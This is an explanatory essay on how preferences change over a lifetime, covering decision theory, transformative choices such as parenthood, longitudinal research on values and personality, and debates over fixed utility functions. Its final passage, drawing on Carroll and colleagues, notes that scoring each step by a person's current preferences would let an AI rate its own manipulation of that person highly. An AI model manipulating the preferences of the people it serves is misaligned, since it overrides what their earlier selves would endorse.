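# Preference Change over a Lifetime and Transformative Experience

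## What changes when a person's preferences change?

Preference change is a change in what a person values, not just in what they believe about the facts. It can take decades, as when someone who loved danger at twenty wants quiet at sixty, or it can happen quickly, after a birth, a religious conversion or a serious illness. Economists ask whether they can model people as if their tastes were fixed. Psychologists measure how much values shift with age and how well people predict the shift. Philosophers mostly focus on the problem that preference change creates for choice. People ordinarily decide by asking what they want, but some decisions, such as whether to become a parent, change the wants they would use to judge them. Anyone who acts on another person's behalf and tries to give them what they want faces the same difficulty, because what that person wants may change over time.

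### Utility and expected utility

Much of the discussion borrows its vocabulary from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent what a person prefers and how strongly. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that the act would lead to that outcome. According to the orthodox theory, a rational person picks an act with the highest expected utility.

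Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, introduces the theory with a learner driver who has a test in four weeks and must decide whether to practise. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose the learner finds practice tedious. She gives 10 to passing without it, 8 to passing after it, 2 to failing without it and 0 to failing after it. She thinks practice would raise her chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.8. Then:

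- practising has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4;
- not practising has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2.

So she should practise, even though the outcome she would like best is the one where she passes without bothering.

The sizes of these numbers depend on the choice of scale. If we double each utility and add 1, the two totals become 13.8 and 11.4, and the same act still ranks first. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature. At 20°C, Bristol seems twice as hot as Irkutsk at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50, so the ratio is no longer two to one. Likewise, it is meaningless to say that a person gives one outcome four times the utility of another. Ratios between differences in utility, however, stay the same when the scale changes. The learner's utilities for passing and failing differ by 8 points, and the bother of practising lowers her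 utility by 2, so passing matters four times as much to her as skipping practice on either scale. These comparisons all concern one person at one time. Comparing a person's utilities at thirty with the same person's utilities at fifty requires a common scale, which the theory so far does not provide.

Philosophers also disagree about what credences and utilities describe. Those Pettigrew calls constructivists think a person's preferences among acts come first, and credences and utilities are just whatever numbers would reproduce those preferences. Realists think people really have degrees of belief and strengths of desire, and that these produce their preferences among acts. Pettigrew sides with the realists, mainly because he wants a theory that people could use while deliberating, and people who deliberate do think about what the world is like and what they care about before they rank their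 options. When someone's preference changes, a realist can ask whether new evidence or new values changed it and expect there to be a fact of the matter. For a constructivist, the ranking of acts changes first, and the division into belief and value comes afterwards.

### Beliefs, means and ends

Suppose the learner's instructor tells her that she drives better than she feared. She now puts her chance of passing at 0.8 without practice and 0.9 with it. The expected utility of practising is now 7.2 and that of not practising is 8.4, so her preference reverses and she would rather not practise. Only her beliefs have changed, since she gives all four outcomes the same utilities as before.

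A change in means is a little harder to classify. Suppose she wanted the licence only to reach a job across the valley, and then a bus route opens. She loses interest in the licence and starts wanting a season ticket. In one sense she wants something different now, but her end, getting to work, hasn't changed, and her new belief about how to get there explains why she now wants the ticket instead. Whether a modeller records a change in utility depends on how finely they describe the outcomes. The utility of "has a licence" falls, but the utility of "can get to work" stays the same.

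A person can also change what they value for its own sake, which is preference change in the strict sense. One of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band because she placed enormous value on the emotional side of life. She has since stopped caring about that side of life and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, some friends invite her to join their new band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Her preference has changed because she no longer wants what she used to want, not because she has learned something discouraging about bands or because physics is a better route to her old goal.

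A rough test for separating the cases is whether the earlier self, given all the later self's information but keeping her own values, would make the same choice as the later self. The learner's earlier self, told what the instructor said, would also skip the practice, but Blandine's earlier self, told everything Blandine now knows, would still join the band. The test is hard to apply because information can also cause a change of values without giving a reason for it. Pettigrew mentions people who receive a terminal or chronic diagnosis. A patient with a few years to live may stop saving for old age, which follows from the old values and a new belief about the future. The patient may also stop caring about professional standing, which need not follow from anything the doctor said. Some economists have argued that, if what people want is described carefully enough, every apparent change of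 values turns out to be a change of belief or circumstance.

Changes of value also have different sources. A person may gradually absorb the outlook of a changing culture, and some values shift with age. Other changes follow from the person's own decisions. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, has job offers from the police and from a council conservation department. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and with those values she would find police work frustrating. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs, so her choice of career will partly determine the values by which she later judges it. She expects that police training would make her value conformity more, enough for the job to suit her.

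### The two dates of a preference

A person holds a preference at one time, but it is often about another time. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare named the combinations in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* discusses. A now-for-now preference is one that a person holds now about their present state, such as wanting a headache to stop. A now-for-then preference is one that they hold now about a later time. A then-for-then preference is one that they will hold at the later time, about that time.

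Now-for-then and then-for-then preferences can conflict. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign an irrevocable instruction to send a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He favours this today, so he has a now-for-then preference for it. But he foresees that in retirement he will want his children to have the money, which is a then-for-then preference against it. Both preferences concern the same money in the same years, but he holds them at different times.

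Some conflicts of this kind are easy to resolve. Pettigrew's Erik can pay an extra £50 into his scheme this month and receive, if he lives to ninety, a trip to a theme park full of violent rides. Erik would love such a trip now but expects to hate it at ninety. Most people in his position would stop wanting the trip for their ninety-year-old self once they noticed this. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) explains why Erik's case feels different from Fernando's. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that the person wants the thing later only if they will still want it then. Erik's taste for rides is plausibly like that. Desires that express ideals usually are not. Bykvist's example is his own wish to be honest and healthy in the future, which covers even a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer cares. If Fernando's wish to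 give to charity is an ideal in this sense, the news that he will lose it gives him no reason to drop it today, and he might even sign the form sooner.

Hare's labels are relative to a moment, so the label that fits a preference can change as time passes. When Blandine was younger, her wish to spend her adult life in a band was a now-for-then preference. She has reached the "then" and no longer has the preference, but it concerned the choice she now faces. In general, a past preference about the present was a now-for-then preference when the person held it.

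Hare did not settle which of these preferences should count. In a passage from *Moral Thinking* quoted in Hajdin's *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory* (1990), he requires people to have an overriding preference now for satisfying their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible. Fernando's charitable plan would then have to yield to what he will want in retirement. Hajdin comments that this requirement can easily look ad hoc. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hare also wrote that he still believed a full account would give weight to all preferences. On such an account, Fernando's charitable plan would count too.

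### Ana's choice

In some changes of value, the person cannot know beforehand what the new life will be like. Epistemic transformation is learning what an experience is like when the only way to learn is to have it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian fruit for the first time. Personal transformation is a change in a person's core preferences or sense of who they are. A transformative experience, as the philosopher L. A. Paul defined the term in 2014, involves both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* treats becoming a parent as her standard case.

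Pettigrew came to the subject through that case. He writes that he spent more than a decade unable to decide whether to adopt a child. At that point, he would have disliked seeing his friends less. But he had watched some of those friends become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with friends, though they liked their friends no less than before. He saw that the same might happen to him, and he did not know how that should affect his decision.

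In a simplified version of his problem, Ana is deciding whether to have a child. She now gives having a child a utility of 3 and staying childless a utility of 6. If she has a child, her values will change, and she will give having a child a utility of 9 and staying childless a utility of 2. If she does not, her utilities will stay the same.

| | Having a child | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|
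| Ana now | 3 | 6 |
| Ana later, if she has a child | 9 | 2 |
| Ana later, if she stays childless | 3 | 6 |

Each row belongs to one self, which is shorthand for Ana at one time with the preferences she holds then. There is only one Ana. The top row shows her now-for-then preferences about the years ahead, and the lower rows show the then-for-then preferences she might come to have.

The example makes three assumptions. First, all the numbers are on one scale, so a 9 in the second row represents more utility than a 6 in the first. Second, Ana knows the whole table in advance, which Paul would deny. Third, the utilities describe complete outcomes, with the money, the sleep and the friendships already counted, so when Ana's rating of parenthood moves from 3 to 9, she has come to value the same life differently rather than corrected a mistake about what parenthood involves.

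Ana will come to prefer whichever life she chooses. As a mother she will prefer her life to the childless one, by 9 to 2, and without a child she will prefer the childless life, by 6 to 3. Bykvist describes the same pattern in a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden. A person can also come to prefer whichever option they rejected. Bykvist's unmarried person will wish to be single if he marries, because marriage will give him perfectionist ideas that his own marriage cannot meet, and will wish to be married if he stays single. Ana is luckier, since she cannot end up preferring the life she turned down. But she also cannot decide by asking which choice she would later approve of, because she would approve of either.

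Expected utility theory does not resolve this for her. Its formula has a place for one utility function, and Ana's table contains two different sets of numbers. She has to decide which to put in, or how to make one set out of several, before she can calculate anything. Philosophers have offered five main kinds of answer to the question of whose preferences should count:

- Her past preferences. Ana would give weight to what she wanted earlier in life, perhaps most of all to the values she has held longest.
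- Her present preferences. She would use the numbers she has when she decides. These may already include some concern for what she will want later, and Pettigrew accepts that on a constructivist reading of utility they would have to.
- Her future preferences. She would use the numbers she will have when she lives with the results. In her case there are two candidates for that role, and her decision determines which of them will exist.
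- A combination. She would take an aggregate utility, a weighted average of the utilities that her different selves assign to each outcome, and would then need some way to set the weights.
- An endorsed course of change. She would count the preferences that she reaches by a route she approves of, where someone has to specify the standpoint and the time from which she does the approving.

The last of these draws on attitudes that the other four can leave out. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything and dislikes frivolity, but he would like to become a little more frivolous. He thinks his friend Gail gets the balance right, and he is sure that if he spent more time with her, his preferences would drift towards hers. His wish to change would not appear in his ranking of serious and frivolous pursuits. Ana's table also doesn't show how she regards her own possible change. She could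 give having a child a 3 today and either welcome or dread becoming someone who gives it a 9.

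## How much do values change over a life, and do people foresee it?

Ana knew exactly how having a child would change her values. Real people have to guess, and their best evidence is research that followed other people for years. Psychologists usually give the same people a questionnaire every few years, asking how much they care about things like security, pleasure or helping others, and compare the answers.

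Many of these studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges ten basic values in a circle so that neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence, which covers benevolence towards people close by and universalism, a concern for everyone and for nature. Hedonism falls between openness and self-enhancement. When Aneri chose between the police and the council, she had to weigh conformity against self-direction, which are on opposite sides of the circle.

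Researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings, so that the scores reflect the person's priorities rather than a tendency to rate everything highly. These scores are the closest thing to a long-run record of what people care about, though they aren't utilities, because people don't use them to rate whole outcomes.

### Shifts in the average and changes of rank

Suppose three people rate the importance of security at thirty and again at fifty.

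| | At thirty | At fifty, if everyone shifts | At fifty, if people reshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cleo | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If everyone's rating rises by a point, the average does too, but Dev still cares most about security and Ben least. If people swap ratings instead, the average stays at 3 even though nobody keeps their old rating. Psychologists call a change in the average "mean-level change". They measure reshuffling with the rank-order correlation, which is 1 when everyone keeps their place and near 0 when you can't predict the later ranking from the earlier one. They can also compare how one person ranks her own values at the two dates.

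Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, used all three measures on 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who answered seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Over the twelve years, the rank-order correlation averaged 0.44 across nine values. But the correlation between 2008 and 2009 was only 0.53, and it is hard to believe that people's values changed that much in a year. Most of the gap between 0.53 and a perfect correlation of 1 is probably noise from vague items, passing moods and careless answers. If we treat the one-year figure as a measure of noise alone, the stability of the underlying values over twelve years is about 0.44 / 0.53, or 0.83. This estimate is rough, and too high if some real change happened in the first year, but it is a better guide than the raw 0.44.

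People's rankings of their own values were steadier. The median correlation between a person's 2008 and 2020 rankings was 0.70, but for a quarter of people the correlation was below 0.47, and one person's ranking almost exactly reversed. The youngest group, born from 1980 to 1992, changed most. Their ratings of stimulation and power fell, stimulation by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, while their ratings of security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence rose. But the group had only 106 people, and the stimulation score comes from a single item, "an exciting life".

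Only about a quarter of the original panel answered every survey, so Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, studied the same panel but included people who had missed some surveys. This gave them 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70. The average shifts were small. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ) a year, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. Over eleven years, the rise in universalism adds up to about 0.23 standard deviations.

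Leijen and colleagues attribute most of the difference in values between old and young people to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most of it to age. Age is the survey year minus the birth year, so no dataset can fully separate the effects of age, generation and historical period without a further assumption. If the difference is generational, a woman of 25 can't predict her future values from those of today's 60-year-olds.

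The longest record comes from Germany, where Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed 7,833 people born between 1966 and 1978, whose average age went from 21 in 1990 to 45 in 2016. Among those without a degree, openness to change fell from 3.00 to 2.57 on a four-point scale and conservation rose from 3.11 to 3.47, with most of the change between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties. The conservation score came from two items, a happy partnership and having children, and people can come to care more about these without caring more about tradition. The rise therefore does not by itself show that people grow conservative with age, as folk wisdom holds. The same team also followed 242 peace activists from about 28 to 46, using items on social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and conservation rose there too, from 4.67 to 5.16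 on a nine-point scale.

### Personality

Researchers have far more data on personality traits than on values. Traits describe how a person usually feels and behaves, not what she prefers, so someone can become more organised without changing what she wants. Most researchers use the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion).

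Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, pooled 152 longitudinal studies. Over intervals of about seven years, the rank-order correlation of personality traits rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at thirty and about 0.74 between fifty and seventy. Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, pooled newer studies with 178,503 participants and found that this correlation rose little after 25. Average trait levels kept moving toward maturity, and emotional stability rose more than earlier work had suggested.

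In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) estimated how personality changes across adulthood, using data from eight panels and 166,971 people. Between ages 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. For comparison, life satisfaction fell by 0.51.

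### Parenthood, conversion and university

Ana can't tell from any of this how having a child would affect her values. Comparing parents before and after a birth mixes the effect of the child with ordinary ageing, and comparing parents with childless people mixes it with whatever made the parents want children. The best studies measure people's values before the event, follow a similar group who don't go through it, and compare the changes, though unmeasured differences between the groups can still bias the results.

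*Personality Trait Development During the Transition to Parenthood* (Van Scheppingen et al., 2016) compared Australian first-time parents with non-parents and found little sign that parenthood changed the Big Five personality traits. Parenthood may change values, however. *Value Change in Men and Women Entering Parenthood* (Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo, 2018) found that new mothers' priorities moved towards conservation. Conservation also rises among adults generally during the years when most people have children, so age may explain part of this shift.

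The evidence on religious conversion is weaker. Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo reviewed the research in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* (1999) and concluded that conversion changes basic traits little but can transform goals, identity and sense of purpose. Much of that research relies on converts describing their former selves, and they may remember a bigger change than actually occurred. Population averages don't help much, because some people become more religious while others become less so, and these changes offset each other. In the panels that Wright and colleagues pooled, the average importance of religion changed less over the lifespan than any of the other 31 measures.

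There is good evidence that people who go to university already hold different values from those who don't. At about 21, the Germans who obtained a degree at some point already scored 0.16 higher on openness to change and 0.15 higher on self-transcendence than those who never did, and the gaps were the same size at about 45. Some had already started their courses at 21, so university may have had an early effect, but if education steadily made people more liberal, the gaps should have widened. Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the Link Between Higher Education and Liberal Values*, compared British siblings, who share much of their background, and found that university itself explained only a small part of graduates' more liberal attitudes.

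Some student samples do show large changes. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports that agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations over six years among 244 students. Figures for students alone can't separate the effect of the training from that of six years of early adulthood.

Selection and influence can also reinforce each other. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study in which the psychologist Anat Bardi and her co-authors measured the values of English police trainees before training and nine months later. People who already considered a value important were more likely to develop it further than people who held opposing values. If that is right, Aneri's slight preference for conformity makes police work more likely to strengthen that preference.

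### What people expect

People have a fair idea of what changes over a life. Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. For the 24 characteristics that the panels also covered, the ratings correlated at 0.59 with the measured net changes. But the participants underestimated change in all of the Big Five personality traits.

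People seem to expect less change in themselves than in people in general. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some to recall their personality, values or tastes ten years earlier and others to predict them ten years ahead. They then compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. At every age, people predicted less change than those a decade older remembered. In another experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 for a present-day concert by the band that was their favourite ten years earlier.

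The design is limited because it compares different people and relies on memory. The researchers compared remembered personality change with the change found in a panel that had measured the same people about ten years apart. The amounts were similar, but this check did not cover values.

Predicted ratings can also understate how much change people expect. Suppose a man is sure that his rating of tradition will move by two points but has no idea in which direction. His best single guess is his present rating, so the researcher records a prediction of no change. Ten years later he remembers a change of two points, and he seems to have been under an illusion when he only didn't know the direction. Asking people how much they expect to change, in either direction, avoids this problem, but the method still relies on other people's memories.

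People also mispredict their own feelings. Gilbert and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked junior academics how they would feel after a decision about tenure, a permanent post. They expected to be clearly less happy for several years if they were refused, but academics who had failed to get tenure were about as happy as those who had succeeded. Levine and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that question wording inflates such errors. Participants often predict how they will feel about an event but later report how they feel in general, and their predictions look much more accurate when both questions are about the event.

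Disability is the classic case in research on how people adapt. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, interviewed 29 people whom accidents had paralysed. They rated their present happiness at 2.96 out of 5, against 3.82 in a comparison group. That gap is not small, and nobody had measured the participants before their accidents, though people often cite the study as proof that we adapt to anything. Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, used German and British panels that had surveyed people before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little.

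Momentary mood can differ from life satisfaction. Riis and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, had 49 dialysis patients and 49 matched healthy people record their moods repeatedly over a week. The two groups reported similar moods, although the healthy participants had expected the patients to feel much worse. So outsiders can overestimate how miserable an illness makes daily life, even where disability has a lasting negative effect on people's satisfaction with their lives. Whether preferences that have adapted to such conditions deserve full weight is a separate, moral question.

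### Telling change from noise

Someone who answers a question differently the second time may have changed her mind or answered carelessly. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this over days instead of years. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including the years of life they would gain, dependent children, past drinking and criminal record. Each session had 60 pairs, and six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

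When people were shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted.

The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, giving every feature a weight, and checked how often one person's models from different sessions would pick the same patient. Agreement tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers split participants at the median, which always puts about half in the unstable group, so the size of that group doesn't show how many people's models changed.

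Less stable participants were harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants who were less stable on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers. Among the less stable participants, predictions also tended to get worse as more questions passed since training.

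Timing can help separate real change from noise. Careless answering should cause about as many reversals within a 22-minute session as between sessions a week apart, whereas real change should cause more reversals as time passes. Two models, each fitted to 60 noisy answers, will differ somewhat even if the person's values are fixed, so the evidence for change is the growth in that difference over time, which was small.

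A consistent direction also helps distinguish real change from random error, which shouldn't push the same way session after session. The steadier participants relied on fewer features as the study went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't settle which, and they suggest asking people for their reasons. But *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering questions, so the early sessions may have helped create the views that the later ones recorded.

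### Groups and individuals

Some forecasts about groups are fairly safe, at least in the rich Western countries that nearly all of this evidence comes from. Young adults will probably come to care less about excitement, and their values will change faster before their mid-thirties than after.

Forecasts for one person are much less accurate. In the Dutch panel, age, gender, generation, time and economic conditions together explained between 0.4% and 5.7% of the variation in people's values. In the German population sample, roughly half of the variation was within individuals, but individual trends over time explained only about 5% to 10% of the total. The rest of the within-person variation includes noise and temporary changes.

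The peace activists show how often a person's values can move in the opposite direction from the group average. Their conservation scores rose by about 0.11 points every four years, but individual rates of change had a standard deviation of around 0.17. If those rates followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the activists had falling conservation scores. The average rise in self-transcendence was smaller, so under the same assumption nearly two in five had falling scores on that value. Ana can reasonably expect to care less about excitement at 45 than she did at 25, but these studies give her no good reason to write a 9 rather than a 4 for how she would value life as a mother.

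## Could one fixed utility function explain every change?

Some economists and philosophers would say that Ana's table has too many rows, because they think a person has one utility function for life and an apparent change of values is really a change in something else. If they are right, nobody has to choose between past, present and future preferences, and Ana can put her single function into the usual formula.

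The view that one fixed utility function explains every preference change has two versions. In the first, people don't know parts of their own utility function and learn more about it as they live. In the second, the function is u(x, s), where x is what happens to a person and s is her condition at the time, such as her skills, habits, health and mood. Her condition changes, but the function stays the same.

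### Discovering what one always wanted

Suppose having a child has always been worth either 9 or 2 to Ana, and she doesn't know which. If her credence that it is worth 9 is 1/7, the expected utility is 1/7 × 9 + 6/7 × 2 = 3, which is the number in the top row of her table. After the birth she finds out that it is worth 9. On this account she has learned something about herself, much as the learner driver learned something about her driving.

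This explains the column for staying childless less well than the other. Ana's utility for staying childless also falls, from 6 to 2, even though she has been childless all her life. She could have been wrong about that too, since she has never been childless at fifty, but it would be odd to be so wrong about the life she knew best.

A fixed utility function also has trouble explaining changes that people foresee. If Ana is only discovering her utilities, she can't expect her rating of having a child to move in a particular direction, because her current 3 is already the average of the ratings she might end up with, weighted by her credences. If she were sure of ending up at 9, she should rate it 9 today. But in the original example she knows the whole table in advance and still rates it 3. Similarly, if Fernando thought his retired self would simply know better what he had wanted all along,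 he would adopt that self's preference about his pension now.

This argument only works for people who foresee the change. Most twenty-year-olds don't know how far their love of excitement will fade, so the fading could still be a discovery.

A related but stronger view holds that there is one correct utility function, which people learn about as they learn any other fact. Pettigrew accepts that this view could explain every case, but he thinks it requires an extreme and implausible objectivism about value.

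### Putting the person's condition into the function

The u(x, s) version is very plausible in small cases. Pettigrew imagines choosing an ice cream on Monday for delivery on Friday. He prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays, so he should obviously order the chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating equally on both days, and only the flavour that gives him that pleasure changes. His brother once refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. This is funny because the brother was using his current tastes to judge a meal he would eat after they had changed.

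Utility of this kind is state-dependent, meaning that an outcome's utility depends on the state in which the person receives it. The Unchanging Utility Solution is Pettigrew's name for the claim that all apparent changes of value work like the ice cream example.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, gave the best-known defence of something like a single fixed utility function. They proposed that tastes are stable over time and similar between people. In their view, an economist who explains behaviour by a change of taste should keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes. They accepted that nobody could prove the thesis directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness.

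Their main device is to say that people don't want market goods for themselves. People want things that they produce out of goods, time and skill. One of these is the appreciation of music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that hearing good music tends to strengthen a person's taste for it. Stigler and Becker replaced the growing taste with a growing stock of music capital:

- utility depends on music appreciation M and on everything else, Z;
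- M depends on the hours spent listening, t, and on the stock of music capital, S;
- S depends on past appreciation and on education.

In an invented example, a woman has ten free hours a week. Her appreciation, M, is S × t, Z is the hours she spends on other things, and her utility is √M + √Z. If we ignore the future for now, she divides her hours each week to get the highest utility that week.

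| Music capital | Hours needed for one unit of appreciation | Hours she listens | Appreciation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8 | 32 | 7.1 |

Her utility function is the same in every row, even though over the years she goes from two hours of music a week to eight and her friends would say she has fallen in love with it. The change is in how long she needs to produce a unit of appreciation, which falls from four hours to fifteen minutes. Stigler and Becker call this time a shadow price, since no shop charges it.

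Their full formula for the shadow price is w/MP − A, where w is the value of an hour, MP is the extra appreciation that another hour produces, and A is the value of the future time that today's listening will save. A tends to shrink with age and approaches zero at the end of life, so a young listener has more reason than an old one to sit through difficult concerts.

With heroin, the stock moves the other way. Each use produces euphoria but reduces the stock that makes later use effective. Suppose the user has ten units of money and his utility is −1/M − 1/Z, where M is the money he spends on other things and Z is euphoria, so he cuts back only a little on euphoria when it becomes more expensive. As his stock falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25, his spending on heroin rises from 3.3 to 5 to 6.7 and his euphoria falls from 13.3 to 5 to 1.7, even though his taste for euphoria has not changed.

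Stigler and Becker treated advertising and fashion in a similar way. An advertisement changes what consumers believe they will get from a product, and followers of fashion want social distinction, which different clothes provide in different years. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) grouped the influences on a person into two stocks: personal capital from past experiences and social capital from other people.

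This is more than relabelling because it makes predictions, such as that a tax will reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good only slightly but reduce use of a beneficially addictive one much more. But the explanation depends mostly on the stocks, which nobody observes directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the functions describing what households produce from goods are very difficult to determine. Stigler and Becker wrote that they had partly translated "unstable tastes" into variables in these functions. They also called their hypothesis trivial, since they were only urging economists to push their standard logic as far as it will go.

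Economists can also treat fixed tastes as one modelling option among several. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares three models. In the first, only new information changes preferences. In the second, prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, so can desires. A researcher who starts from the third model can still find that desires did not change in a given case.

### Pettigrew's objections

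What stays constant is easy to identify in the ice cream case, but harder for Aneri, who will value conformity much more after police training than she does now. Pettigrew thinks the most natural candidate is that she always values getting what she prefers at the time. That sounds like cheating, because her preferences still change, but it gives her a way to decide. She scores each moment of a possible life by how far it gives her what she wants at that moment, then adds up the scores.

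Pettigrew objects that this puts too much weight on satisfaction in the moment. His character Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing, she will badly want to have written a book, though she won't much like the writing. Once she has finished, she will no longer care about having done it. So the novel never gives her what she wants at the time she wants it, and the sum favours not writing it. Yet it seems rational for her to spend years working towards something she cares about the whole time.

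A defender of the fixed utility function could let each self rate the whole life instead of just its own moment, so that Chinara's writing selves also count the finished book. Pettigrew does not object to that version. But it adds up the utilities of different selves, so it is a way of combining changing preferences rather than denying that they change.

Pettigrew also thinks the method makes it too easy to change one's values. Suppose conservation work would satisfy Aneri's present values to degree 6, and police work would satisfy her future values to degree 6.1. The method then requires her to join the police, however drastically the training changes her. He asks what it would mean to value something if you would change your values in any way that got you more of whatever you valued next.

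### Whose evaluation the function contains

The same method implies that Ana should have the child, because the mother she would become rates her life a 9 and the childless woman rates hers a 6. But this works only if the two ratings are on the same scale. Halving the mother's row, to 4.5 and 1, changes its scale but not her preferences. The method then implies that Ana should stay childless, because 4.5 is less than 6.

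Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains the error by pointing out that a person's condition can cause her preferences without being something that those preferences rank. In one of his examples, a person's taste for comfort grows with the comfort he already has. His utility is α log c + (1 − α) log e, where c is comfort, e is excitement, and α is his present comfort divided by 100. When he has 60 units of comfort, he prefers 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement to the reverse. When he has 40, he prefers 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement, so, like Ana, he prefers whichever life he is living.

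Within any one condition α is a constant, so we can divide the whole function by α, or by 1 − α, without changing any of the preferences it represents. This is a problem for comparing the two lives by giving each the α that it would produce. The results below use natural logarithms.

| | 60 comfort, 40 excitement | 40 comfort, 60 excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Original function | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Divided by α | 6.55 | 9.83 |
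| Divided by 1 − α | 9.83 | 6.55 |

The three functions fit the man's preferences equally well, but they imply three different answers about which life is better. According to Broome, this is because such a function contains a separate ranking for each condition and no information comparing one ranking with another.

The music example has the same gap. If we divide the listener's utility by √S, she still listens for two, five and then eight hours, but her utility now falls from 7.1 to 3.5 as she learns. We can't tell from her weekly hours which function is right. We could tell from her willingness to pay for music lessons, which would show that she wants the skill, as Stigler and Becker assume. But then she is ranking the skill by her present preferences, so we have learned only what she now thinks of a condition she might enter. In Ana's case, her present opinion of becoming a mother is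 only one of the opinions at issue.

The ice cream case is easy because the Monday self and the Friday self both want to have chocolate on Friday. Similarly, someone who has just eaten breakfast and someone who hasn't can agree that breakfast should go to people who are hungry. Adding the person's condition to the utility function does no harm in these cases because every self would accept the resulting ranking, but Ana's selves would not accept such a ranking.

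One reply is that people can also have preferences about living a certain life with certain values. Ana might compare "being a mother with a mother's values" with "being childless with my present values", and her answer would put both lives in one ranking. Philosophers call these extended preferences. Broome doubts that everyone's would match. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, because he cares about knowledge even when he imagines a life in which he wouldn't. He expects the adviser to prefer the opposite. If Ana's selves differ in this way, she again has to ask whose extended preferences count. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, found the idea more coherent than critics had supposed, but not a promising basis for comparing different people's well-being.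 Other ways of putting selves on one scale need assumptions that go beyond what each self prefers.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers the same proposal in formal models of AI systems that act for a person over many steps. In these models, a reward function scores each step, and θ stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences. The proposal is to treat θ as one more fact about the world and use a single reward function that takes it as an input.

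Carroll and colleagues reply that the single function can be read in two ways. On the first reading, each step should be evaluated using the θ the person has at that step. This is a substantive and questionable moral choice, because someone happily being manipulated by an AI would rate the manipulation highly, and this rule ignores her earlier self, who might have rated it very low. On the second, the function leaves open which θ should be used for which step, so it doesn't answer the question.

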